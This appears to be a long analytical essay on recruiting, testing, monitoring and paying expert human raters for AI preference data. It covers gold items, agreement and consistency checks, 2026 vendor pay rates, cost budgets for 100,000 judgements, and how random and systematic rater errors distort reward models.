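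The best way to make gold items is probably to start from something whose truth the developer knows independently. The developer can use large numbers of old forecasting questions whose outcomes it knows and the applicants don't. It can also insert a flaw into a sound analysis. OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) did something similar, sometimes collecting misleading answers that were clearly wrong but took readers a long time to see through.

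Planted flaws give a reliable answer key without an expert verdict on every comparison. But an expert still has to confirm that the original was sound, and the test covers only the kinds of flaw its writers thought of. A rater who is good at spotting a swapped number may be bad at noticing that an argument ignores the best objection to it.

### Comparing verdicts and running a trial

Many developers use their own opinions as an answer key, which takes less work to make than other kinds. For WebGPT, the researchers did about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to all raters. Raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. When one person called a tie and the other had a preference, it counted as half an agreement.

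It is hard to infer accuracy from these figures. If two people each choose correctly 84% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 73% of two-way choices. Two people who are right much less often will also agree on 73% if they share enough of their mistakes. Comparing raters with researchers catches applicants who misunderstood the instructions or clicked at random, but it can't identify someone who judges better than the researchers.

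InstructGPT's results are a reason not to expect too much from this kind of screening. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors from the same vendors without testing them. These contractors agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those who had passed the test. Perhaps the test favoured people who notice things that others miss, which would make them disagree more. The agreement rates don't measure which group was more accurate.

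Agreement can also improve a great deal without new raters. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset of safety judgements, reports that agreement between raters and researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months of close contact. The two groups had disagreed about whether an incorrect answer counts as harmful, and about how a model should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers decided that their criteria had been too simple, and changing them raised agreement by about 15%. Replacing the raters because of low agreement would have removed people who could do the job with better criteria.

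High agreement may also mean that raters have learned to say what the researchers want. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), the researchers checked at least 10% of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. They didn't require 100%, partly because of the cost and partly because it might add their own biases to the data. If researchers know less about a subject than their raters do, even a 90% rule could make the data worse.

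A paid trial shows how someone works over several hours. WebGPT gave applicants a trial of this length and checked the work by hand. Raters in the project compared two answers at a time. For each answer, they judged whether the references were trustworthy, how well each claim was supported, and whether it was relevant. They then compared the answers on several qualities before giving an overall verdict. Each comparison took about ten minutes on average.

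Researchers who read an applicant's trial work can see whether the applicant chose the right answer for a good reason, which a gold item doesn't reveal, and whether their attention holds up. However, the reader must understand the subject well enough to assess the reasons, so a trial in patent law needs a patent lawyer on the developer's side. Applicants who know that someone is reading may also take more care during the trial than they will in their third month on the job.

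### Were these raters good enough?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the team behind the forum LessWrong, argued there that most raters in practice were low-context, meaning they had little background in what they were judging. He described them as crowdworkers who received light training and spent a few minutes on each item.

One of WebGPT's authors replied that this misrepresented the work. WebGPT's raters were mostly graduates who worked from a 17-page manual and had passed a trial that researchers checked by hand. The author estimated that a third of the effort in WebGPT went into moving from hasty crowdworkers to this process. The share was about two-thirds if it included the work on references, which helped raters check claims.

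Habryka conceded that he had at one point understated how long raters spent, and that the difference mattered, but he didn't think it changed much. He thought contractors from Upwork and Scale AI were not very different from Mechanical Turk workers, many of whom also have degrees, and he still considered ten minutes per comparison to be only a few minutes.

The WebGPT author is right that this was serious work and that human feedback isn't just people clicking at random. But the instructions support Habryka on the question of expertise. Raters had to decide whether each claim had a reliable reference or was common knowledge. They did not have to find out whether an answer was true, because *WebGPT* held that asking for independent research would be difficult and subjective.

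A careful graduate can do that in ten minutes for most subjects. Deciding whether 40 past coalitions are a fair comparison for the present one takes longer and requires different knowledge. Much of the detailed work also had little effect on the model, because the researchers trained only on the final verdict. When they tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings too, it didn't become much more accurate.

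The two disagreed less than it seemed, because the WebGPT author also expected raters to need more help as models improved. The research that author was most enthusiastic about was on having models provide that help.

### What effort can't replace

If ten minutes is too short, a developer could hire capable non-specialists and give them more time. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives some idea of how much that would help. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human results, and the table adds the gain over guessing.

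| Who answered | Accuracy | Gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among four options | 25% | – |
| Highly skilled non-experts, with unrestricted web access and over 30 minutes per question on average | 34% | 9 points |
| Experts who had or were studying for a doctorate in the field | 65% | 40 points |

The experts' figure rises to 74% when adjusted for problems they identified in retrospect. So half an hour of intelligent searching added less than a quarter as much as years of study did.

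The gap between experts and non-experts would probably be smaller for rating. GPQA's non-experts had to choose among four options with no reasoning given, whereas a rater reads two answers that explain their reasoning, and may be able to spot a contradiction without knowing the field. GPQA's question writers also chose questions that search engines don't help with, while a user's question often has a good explanation online. Even so, non-experts who did as badly as they did on GPQA would in many cases have to rely on how convincing an answer sounded.

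GPQA also indicates how much expert work trustworthy gold items require. Its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, contains only questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Each item needed at least three specialists, including the writer, and only 198 of the 448 questions qualified. The method works in physics because experts who solve a problem separately tend to reach the same answer. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness in political science, where two experts might agree about a coalition because they had read the same influential book.

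### Judging skill and the search for superjudges

The best evidence that good judgement is a separate skill from domain expertise comes from forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked people to forecast world events and identified the most accurate as "superforecasters". It could select people by their results because their forecasts could eventually be checked against what happened.

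*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* reports that the superforecasters stayed accurate for years, without falling back towards the average. People who score high by luck do fall back. For example, only about 41% of those who pass the 30-item test described earlier would pass a second one. The superforecasters' lasting accuracy is therefore good evidence that the project had found a real skill.

Forecasting skill was also partly teachable. Researchers could trace it to particular methods and habits of thought, and superforecasters did better still in teams. Brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy even one to two years later. If judging arguments is similar, a developer could train more good raters instead of relying on finding people who are already excellent.

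Irving and Askell suggest looking in the same way for "superjudges", people who are good at judging debates in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. A developer could look for people whose verdicts match those of other judges, known experts, or people who had more time to think. Irving and Askell say that it isn't obvious that good filters exist, and that testing a filter requires questions with known answers, at least during the experiment.

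Screening depends most on whether judging skill transfers between fields. If it does, a developer can largely work around the lack of answer keys in some fields by testing applicants on mathematics and old forecasting questions, where correct answers are available, and then asking the best of them to judge policy analysis, where they aren't. If it doesn't, the developer needs a separate set of questions with known answers for every field, including fields where it can't reliably produce them.

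Irving and Askell think skill at judging reasoning might transfer between fields, but leave the question open. Researchers could test this by giving the same people questions with known answers in several fields and checking whether those who score well in one also score well in the others. They would have to control for general intelligence and effort, since a diligent person will do a little better at everything.

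In an informal experiment by Irving and Askell, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question in front of a layperson, with one of them arguing for the false answer. The layperson believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater didn't notice and so never corrected. Irving and Askell fixed this in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions. The mistake happened in only one debate, but it is easy to imagine an excellent judge of arguments making it when rating a written answer, with nobody to ask.

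### Monitoring raters

A rater who passed every test can become tired, careless or bored. A common way to monitor raters is to give several of them some of the same tasks. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, OpenAI generally shared 5% of tasks among ten raters and checked how often their rankings matched.

Checking how often each rater agrees with the others catches raters who have stopped reading, but it can also flag the best rater in the group. If nine raters choose a forecast that gives a coalition a 95% chance of falling, and a tenth notices that nothing supports that figure, the tenth will look the least reliable. Before removing someone who often disagrees with the others, a developer should have an expert look at a few of the disagreements.

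Another method is to check whether raters score similar items consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated similar items more than once in two datasets of human ratings. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version as 0. Scores for pairs of similar items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other.

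They found that inconsistency wasn't just random error. In the second dataset, where raters scored how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The effect is large, but it doesn't prove that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything 95 has few chances to contradict themselves, so some of the consistent raters may just be using the top of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it's still unknown whether filtering raters like this improves a reward model. And these were judgements about harm, on which the raters may have had no settled opinion. An expert comparing two proofs might be much more consistent.

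Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in their consistency. A developer therefore can't predict from an application form who will be inconsistent, and has to test raters by repeating some items. For reasoning tasks, each repeat takes another 20 minutes, and raters may remember a striking argument and repeat their earlier verdict.

Consistency checks also miss raters who are consistently wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the developer meant something else. A rater who always prefers the longer analysis will also pass every check that repeats a comparison.

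How a developer pays raters affects how carefully they work. A rater paid a fixed amount per comparison loses money by stopping to check a reference. OpenAI paid WebGPT's raters by the hour. Anthropic's researchers used both systems and found that it was easier to encourage very high-quality work on sites such as Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, though Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster. Hourly pay removes the reason to rush but doesn't reward accuracy. A bonus for agreeing with other raters would encourage experts to guess the majority's verdict instead of using the expertise they were hired for.

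The work may also tempt people to take shortcuts, and WebGPT's researchers asked their raters whether they had found any. They required raters to complete the whole procedure on only 10% of comparisons, and required only the final verdict on the rest. This probably kept the work bearable, but it left the researchers with a full record for only a small part of the data.

Some of these methods fail when the raters are a product's own users. Users often know their subject better than any contractor, and ChatGPT sometimes shows them two answers and asks which is better. But the developer can't plant gold items in their conversations or ask them to repeat a question. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other, and estimating how attentive each user is from how often they choose the stronger one. In their model,

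$$P(\text{user chooses the stronger model}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how often the stronger model's answer is better, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always pays attention. If the stronger model is better 70% of the time, a fully attentive user will choose it 70% of the time, a random clicker 50%, and someone with an $\eta$ of 0.5 will choose it 60% of the time.

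The method needs a good estimate of $\mu$. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive, if $\mu$ is 0.6, or could be paying very little attention, if $\mu$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.2. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen examples, so the method still needs people who can tell which answers are better.

The method also measures attention rather than judgement. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one will look extremely attentive. A specialist will look careless if the supposedly weaker model is better in their field.

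Raters can now paste the question and both answers into a chatbot and submit its verdict. Those who do may score well on the usual checks, because the chatbot will get many gold items right and two raters who use the same one will tend to agree with each other. The developer then pays an expert's fee for a chatbot's opinion that it could have bought for almost nothing, and the model in training learns the chatbot's mistakes. It's hard to know how common this is, because raters who do it have reason to hide it.

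One defence against raters who rely on a model is to use gold items that leading models get wrong. These raters will then fail unless they notice the error. FrontierMath tested its problems on advanced models for a related reason, to make sure the models couldn't solve them too easily. Developers can also ask raters to explain a verdict in a live conversation, or look for people who submit long comparisons suspiciously quickly. But suitable gold items become harder to find with each new generation of models, because there are fewer questions that the models get wrong and a human expert gets right.

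### When models overtake the specialists

Surge AI, the vendor that supplied most of WebGPT's contractors, published an interview with Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works with the company. He had written a problem that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all got wrong. The models wrote code to search for the answer, as a programmer with decent mathematical ability might, instead of reasoning about the structure of the problem as a mathematician would.

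But when Grechuk gave GPT-5 the steps of the correct method, it got the right answer. He compared it to a talented student who needs some guidance. (Surge AI sells expert feedback, so it had an interest in publishing an example of an expert making a difference.) At that point, a specialist could still find a mistake in the best models' approach and explain how to correct it. But the models already needed help only with the method, and fewer people can supply a method than can check a calculation.

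NDTV reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 had solved Naskręcki's problem in one of 11 attempts. Also in 2026, the First Proof project gave four AI systems ten research problems and had anonymous specialists in the relevant areas grade the answers. Nature reported that the models still fell short of top mathematicians. But according to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear around mid-May that AI could solve some of the hardest mathematical problems.

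Mathematicians can still judge models' work. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and First Proof's graders didn't have to solve the problems faster than the models. But they had to be specialists in the right area, and each area of research mathematics has few specialists. As models stop making the mistakes that any graduate student would catch, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will take a specialist to catch, perhaps after several days of work. Fewer people will therefore be worth hiring as raters, even if nobody's ability has changed.

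Mathematicians found out when models overtook them because the problems had answers. In policy analysis or philosophy, a developer will have no score to show that its model has overtaken its raters. The raters would start to mark down good arguments they didn't follow, and to the developer this would look like ordinary disagreement between the model and its experts.

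## Budgeting for careful judgement

A developer can estimate what its raters will cost before it hires any of them:

$$\text{cost} = N \times t \times w \times k + S + R$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons to be judged, $t$ is the hours each judgement takes, $w$ is hourly pay, and $k$ is the number of raters who judge each comparison. $S$ is the cost of screening applicants and $R$ is the cost of reviewing the raters' work. A vendor that supplies the raters will also charge a fee.

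Doubling any of the first four terms doubles the main part of the bill. Time varies more than pay, although pay gets the most attention. A hard judgement can take a hundred times as long as an easy one, while most specialists earn less than ten times an ordinary rater's hourly pay.

### Why judging reasoning is slow

The two answers about the coalition government show roughly how a rater's time is spent. If each is 600 words long, reading both takes about five minutes. Checking whether 10 of 40 similar coalitions really fell, and whether the ministers said what answer A quotes, might take another seven. The rater then has to work out which claims the 95% and the 40% rest on and whether those claims support them. If that takes eight minutes, the whole judgement takes 20. These figures are invented and modest, since checking whether the 40 coalitions are a fair comparison could take an afternoon.

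Technical fields also have questions that take time to judge. In a job listing, *Medical Expert is no longer accepting applications*, Mercor sought biotech scientists to grade plans for developing drugs. They had to decide whether the assumptions about scaling up production held, whether a test of a drug's potency measured what it claimed to, and whether the criteria for releasing a batch were justified. The grader has to compare the plan with what happens in a laboratory or a factory, because reading it more closely won't answer any of these questions.

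Recording a choice between two answers takes one click, but writing a 150-word critique might add ten minutes, which turns a 20-minute judgement into a 30-minute one and raises its cost by half. The critique takes less time for a rater who has worked through the argument and only needs to type the reasons than for one who chose on a general impression and still has to work them out. Critiques also make review cheaper, because a second expert can check the stated reasons without repeating the whole judgement.

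Writing a rubric takes longer still. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) reports that experts at Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, consult others in their field before writing rubrics. *You Could Be Next*, an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine quoted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, draws on interviews with people who do this work. In 凤凰网's Chinese version, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a writer called Katya describes a project in which people made up a user's question, wrote the ideal answer, and listed everything that made it ideal. Each task took several hours.

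### Expert pay in 2026

Most public figures on expert pay come from Mercor, which has an interest in making the pay look good because it needs to attract experts. Its recruiting guide, *AI Trainer Salary*, compares expert pay with an average for all AI trainers that Mercor compiled from job sites. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports the rates on Mercor's page for experts and in its advertisements. ZipRecruiter's *Ai Training Expert Jobs* and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* give some idea of the range outside Mercor's pages.

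| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI trainers in general | $31 on average | Mercor, from job sites |
| Jobs as an "AI training expert" | $40.50 on average | ZipRecruiter |
| Experts on Mercor | $111 on average | Mercor, reported by Dagens PS |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Mercor's advertisements, reported by Dagens PS |
| Doctors | $110–250 | Mercor's advertisements, reported by Dagens PS |
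| Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | Listings reported by EconoTimes |

The $111 average is uncertain. Mercor's homepage has also given an "average contracted rate" of $90, and according to Dagens PS, the company's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Fast Company that the average was about $125. The figures may cover different months or different groups of people. Since $90 and $125 are both within about a fifth of $111, this uncertainty matters less for budgeting than the time assumed per judgement, which can make a budget wrong by a factor of ten.

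Foody also told Fast Company that demand from AI developers was three to four times what Mercor could supply, although its network included more than 100,000 people. He has reasons to say so, since customers will pay more for experts they think are scarce, and experts are more likely to sign up if they think they are in demand.

Workers' experiences don't fit a general shortage of workers very well. The Turkish news site Bianet reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, and that one contractor for a talent broker saw other people take new tasks within seconds. Companies that are short of workers don't usually cut pay, but according to Futurism, Mercor dismissed thousands of data labellers in 2025 and then rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay.

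Mercor has also expanded quickly. The investment research firm Sacra estimates in *Mercor* that customers' annualised spending through the company rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $2 billion in June 2026. That would have been difficult if Mercor had run out of people to hire. Foody may be right that ability is scarce in some specialties, or he may mean that Mercor can't find and vet people as fast as customers ask for them, which is a recruiting problem that could disappear in a year.

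### The cost of 100,000 judgements

Suppose a developer wants one verdict on each of 100,000 comparisons and pays $111 an hour. At 20 minutes each, the work takes 33,333 hours and costs $3.7 million in wages. If 50 qualified raters each work 20 hours a week, they will finish in about 33 weeks. Twenty hours is in line with vendors' listings. Mercor asked doctors for at least 20 hours a week in its *Medical Expert* listing, and 24-MAG mentioned 15 to 30 in its listing for the *Physician Expert Network*.

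Sacra reports that 60–70% of what Mercor's customers pay goes to the contractors, and the rest is the vendor's fee. Customers therefore pay between 1.4 and 1.7 times the contractors' wages.

| Time per judgement | Hours of work | Wages | Wages plus vendor's fee | Time with 50 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,667 | $185,000 | $264,000–308,000 | Under 2 weeks |
| 20 minutes | 33,333 | $3.7 million | $5.3–6.2 million | 33 weeks |
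| 2 hours | 200,000 | $22.2 million | $31.7–37 million | 200 weeks |

A developer probably wouldn't hire experts for one-minute judgements. Ordinary raters, paid the general average of $31 an hour, could make them for about $52,000 in wages. Switching to two-hour judgements by experts multiplies the wage bill by about 430. The extra time accounts for a factor of 120, and the higher hourly wage for a factor of 3.6.

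The table leaves out the cost of screening and review. The two-stage test described earlier took 171 applicant hours for each strong rater hired, so finding 50 strong raters that way would add about $950,000 if applicants were paid the same $111 an hour. Companies seem to test much less than this. Mercor advises applicants to set aside two to three hours for onboarding and assessment, enough for at most nine 20-minute questions. Having a second expert repeat a tenth of the judgements would add $370,000.

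Having three raters judge every comparison would triple the wages for the 20-minute version to $11.1 million and the time to 100 weeks. The extra judgements are worth paying for only if the raters don't all make the same mistakes.

### When money, people or delay is the limit

A start-up with $500,000 for wages can buy about 4,500 hours of rating, enough for 13,500 judgements of 20 minutes each. Fifty raters would finish these in less than five weeks, so the start-up needs more money or a way to train on fewer judgements, rather than more experts.

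A large developer may be able to afford $22 million for two-hour judgements, but 50 raters would need almost four years to make them. Paying more might persuade the raters to work 30 hours a week instead of 20, but the job would still take more than two and a half years.

Hiring more people would help the developer only if enough of them could judge well. According to Sacra, a single Mercor project can have more than 5,000 contractors. If 5,000 people each worked 20 hours a week and all of them judged well enough, they would finish the two-hour judgements in two weeks. If only one in ten did, those 500 would need 20 weeks. If only one in a hundred did, the developer would be back to 50 raters and almost four years. Whether the project is feasible therefore depends on how common good judgement is among the people a vendor can recruit, and no vendor publishes that number.

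Delay is a separate problem when training depends on fresh judgements. Preference comparisons are most useful when they cover answers the current model would write. After an update, many old comparisons are about mistakes the model no longer makes, and it may make new ones that no rater has seen. Developers therefore collect judgements in rounds. In Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, Lambert describes how a team at Hugging Face bought preference data that arrived in weekly batches over six weeks. The first batches were mainly for calibration, and the goal was to see the data improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. He also mentions that Meta collected its data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

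The developer could split its 100,000 comparisons into 20 rounds of 5,000 and update the model after each. Fifty raters would finish a round in less than two weeks if each judgement took 20 minutes, but would need ten weeks if each took two hours. At the slower pace, the developer would find out only about five times a year whether its instructions to raters were working. A mistake in the first set of instructions could cost it $1.1 million in wages before anyone noticed its effect on the model.

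Hiring more raters would shorten the rounds, but those raters would sit idle while the model trained, and people with other work might not come back for the next round. However many raters there are, a round can't be shorter than the time it takes to make one judgement, review the results and retrain the model. When a judgement takes two hours, that minimum is only a few days, so delay alone is rarely a reason to accept hasty judgements. Delay becomes a serious limit if each judgement takes weeks, as checking a research-level proof might.

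### Human data and computing

$3.7 million is a lot of money for a university but not for a leading AI company. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that human data has nevertheless become a larger cost than compute. They added up the estimated 2024 revenue of labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, and the total was about 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs for that year's leading models.

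The two sides of this comparison don't match very well. The labelling companies' revenue includes work for every customer and for models that were never released, whereas the computing figure covers only the final training runs of well-known models. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they also leave out the cost of building data centres and of the research that precedes a final run.

Research spending is the larger omission. Denain and Wu, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, explain that developers use a lot of computing on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. InfoWorld reports Epoch's estimate that final training runs accounted for only about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. If that share held across the industry, human data would still have been a large expense, but it would have cost about 31% as much as research and development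 rather than three times as much as computing.

Zhu and Kang's growth figures should be treated with similar caution. They report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold, and they attribute the increase largely to Mercor. But Mercor was too small to have raised the total that much. Sacra puts its annualised revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, and Zhu and Kang themselves cite revenue of about $870 million for Scale AI that year. The 88-fold figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates.

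Zhu and Kang estimate that the 600 training examples for SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, would have cost $60,000, or 167 times the $360 spent on computing. For the reasoning model MiniMax-M1, they multiplied about 140,000 training examples by an assumed $100 each and got $14 million, compared with about $500,000 for computing. At $111 an hour, $100 buys 54 minutes of an expert's time, so the assumption isn't extravagant. But MiniMax hasn't published what it spent on labelling, and Zhu and Kang set aside the possibility that the examples came from another model.

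*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) gives a much larger estimate, that paying people to write 64 models' training data from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The paper's argument is about what developers owe the people who wrote the text on the internet. Its figure is little help in estimating the cost of feedback, because raters judge a tiny amount of text by comparison.

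Zhu and Kang conclude that human data will become the bottleneck for AI progress if costs keep growing. In the blog post *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue goes further and calls data "the binding constraint". He puts spending on data vendors at about $7 billion a year and expects it to exceed $100 billion by 2030. Gold quotes a PitchBook analyst who values the industry at $17 billion or more, so there is little agreement about its size. Most of the data willdepue has in mind is records of how people do their jobs, private company data and new training tasks, and expert verdicts on arguments are a small part at most.

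High spending is also weak evidence of a bottleneck, because developers who spend billions of dollars on experts are finding experts to hire. Spending indicates a shortage only if prices rise without bringing in more useful work, and none of these estimates separates price from quantity. By Epoch's estimate, OpenAI's final training runs cost about $500 million. Wages of $3.7 million for 20-minute judgements would add less than 1% to that, and two-hour judgements would add only 4–5%. A company of that size is more likely to be limited by the number of good raters and the time they take than by their pay.

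### A thousand very careful judgements

All of these budgets assume that a model needs 100,000 judgements. If 1,000 were enough, the developer could afford to have an expert spend days on each.

An online forum discussion about training models to handle very long documents included a similar calculation for a budget of $2 million and 1,000 examples. The developer can spend $2,000 on each example, enough for perhaps ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. Fifty raters could complete the 10,000 hours of work in ten weeks. The plan costs little more than half as much as 100,000 judgements of 20 minutes each and takes less than a third of the time.

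The same person imagined a more extreme version, in which 100 skilled employees make 1,000 judgements in 50 days, with one employee spending five days on each. At eight hours a day this comes to 40,000 hours, or $4.4 million at Mercor's average rate. That is a fifth more than it would cost to have raters spend 20 minutes on each of 100,000 comparisons.

The calculation only works if the model has already learned most of what it needs from plentiful, cheaper feedback, so that a few excellent examples are enough to build on that learning. Its author called this plausible but doubted that anyone had started labelling so carefully. The author was also surprised that so few experiments had tested how many examples a model needs in a new domain.

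The assumption is easier to accept for long documents than for policy analysis. Summaries of long and short documents are good for much the same reasons, so the model only has to apply a familiar standard to more text. In policy analysis, the cheap feedback may have taught the model the wrong standard. If 100,000 hurried raters have rewarded confident forecasts like answer A, the model has to unlearn a habit, and that may take many more than the 1,000 careful judgements.

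A thousand examples divided among 20 subjects also leaves only 50 for each. Spending ten hours on a judgement doesn't guarantee that it's correct, particularly if the rater lacks the background to use the time well. People who spend that long on one item will probably also ask a language model for help, which makes the verdict partly the model's.

A developer that needs 100,000 expert judgements has to find hundreds of people, but a few dozen could be enough if methods that stretch a small number of expert verdicts cut that need to 1,000. A large developer could easily afford to test whether such methods work.

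### Shrinking time limits and cancelled projects

A budget of 20 minutes per judgement allows careful work only if raters get that time, and many contractors say they don't. Almost all the Mercor workers who spoke to The Verge and New York Magazine said that as projects went on, the requirements grew, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell.

According to 凤凰网, a retail specialist had the job of writing tasks that an AI model would fail. She said the time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. At that point she switched off the software that monitored her computer and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her task so that they would fail it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written.

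The same cut would reduce a 20-minute judgement to just under nine minutes. Reading the two coalition answers takes five minutes, which would leave the rater less than four to check the facts and think about both arguments. The developer would cut its wage bill by more than half, but it would be paying expert rates for roughly the judgement an ordinary rater could have given.

Some raters respond by working unpaid. Chris, a television writer, said he turned the timer off while he read instructions, and again when he went over the limit, because he was afraid of losing the job. His work may have been as careful as before, but the client's records would understate how long the task took, and a manager who used those records to set the next limit would set it too low.

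The companies have reasons to track and limit raters' time. Raters paid by the hour can earn more by working slowly, people get faster with practice, and the first limit may have been too generous. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Mercor spokeswoman said time-tracking software also stops contractors from using AI to critique AI, and that the company had caught some doing it. The retail specialist's story suggests that the software doesn't always work, and that tight limits give people more reason to get around it.

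Sudden changes to a project can do as much damage. Bianet interviewed a communications expert, identified as Victoria, who said her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay when people ran over, and tripled the number of workers. Her hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks. She also said the rubrics kept changing and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. She left after a little over two months.

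The BeaverTails raters had come to agree closely with their researchers at about that point, and most of Victoria's colleagues were newer than she was. Changing the rubric also causes a problem, because judgements from before and after the change follow different standards. Unless the developer records which rubric applied to each judgement, the model will train on them all as if they followed the same one.

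Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. Bianet also spoke to Deniz, a consultant for the Russian company Yandex. His team of 30 learned by email that their project was over after two years. He had liked the work and trusted his team leaders. If Yandex wants the same kind of judgement again, it will have to train new people or persuade some of those 30 to return.

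These are workers' accounts, mostly under false names, and unhappy workers are more likely to talk to a reporter. Bianet notes that others thrive on the work. None of the accounts measures the accuracy of anyone's judgements, so some of the lost time may not have been needed. A developer can test this cheaply by taking a few hundred judgements from before and after a cut in the time limit, having an expert repeat them with a full hour for each, and comparing how often the expert agrees with the original verdicts in each group.

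## How rater errors reach the model

Raters who misread a sentence or click the wrong button make random errors. These favour no particular kind of answer, so they cancel out over many labels, and a developer can make up for them by buying more. Raters who always prefer the more confident of two forecasts make a systematic error. Their mistakes all favour confident forecasts, so the model only learns the error more thoroughly from extra labels.

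### Random error

Suppose that a rater's intended choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but a fraction $e$ of them come out reversed. The data will show a choice of answer A if the rater meant A and nothing went wrong, or if the rater meant B and the choice flipped. Adding the two cases gives

$$P(\text{A recorded}) = (1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,(1-\sigma(\Delta)) = e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

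Here $\Delta$ is the true reward difference between A and B, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for a crowd in which each rater has their own error rate.

If $\Delta$ is 1, error-free raters choose A 73% of the time. With an $e$ of 0.3, that falls to 59%, and a developer who fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to those choices gets a reward difference of 0.37 instead of 1. The reward model still scores A higher. Random error shrinks reward differences but doesn't reverse them if $e$ is below 0.5, the error rate of flipping a coin.

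The developer pays for the shrinkage in extra labels. When two answers are close, $\sigma(\Delta)$ is roughly $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\Delta}{4}$, so the chance of recording A is about

$$\frac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\,\frac{\Delta}{4}$$

Rater errors multiply the better answer's lead by $1-2e$, but the chance variation in a sample of labels is as large as before. That variation falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to detect the lead equally reliably. For instance, if $\Delta$ is 0.2, error-free raters choose A about 55% of the time, and 400 labels put that result two standard errors above an even split. If $e$ is 0.3, raters choose A 52% of the time, and reaching the same two standard errors takes 2,500 labels.

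| Share of choices flipped | Information per label, compared with no errors | Labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 16% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 4% | 25 times |
| 45% | 1% | 100 times |

If all errors were like this, the choice of raters would depend mostly on price. A rater who flips 30% of choices supplies a quarter as much information per label as one who flips 10%. At the average rates of $31 an hour for AI trainers and $111 for experts, four 20-minute judgements by ordinary raters cost $41 and one by an expert costs $37. The ordinary raters would be much cheaper if they could make each judgement in five minutes without making more mistakes.

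However, raters may make more random errors about some qualities than others. Suppose tone and soundness matter equally, and raters flip 10% of their choices between answers that differ only in tone but 40% of those between answers that differ only in soundness. The reward model then learns a true difference of 1 in tone as 0.78, and a true difference of 1 in soundness as 0.19. It therefore gives tone about four times as much weight, and will usually score a pleasant bad argument above a gruff good one. Although each rater's errors are random, they produce a systematic bias toward style that adding more labels doesn't remove.

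According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to whether it is correct. The excess weight on length could come from raters who like long answers, or from raters who find length much easier to judge than accuracy.

### Systematic error

Imagine a large set of comparisons in which one answer is sound and the other contains a persuasive mistake. Experts make up 20% of the raters and pick the sound answer 90% of the time. The remaining 80% pick it only 40% of the time, because the mistake tends to persuade them. If each comparison goes to a random rater, the share of labels that favour the sound answer is

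$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.5$$

The best-fitting reward difference is the natural logarithm of 0.5/0.5, which is zero. The other raters' labels exactly cancel the experts' excellent ones, so the reward model learns nothing about soundness.

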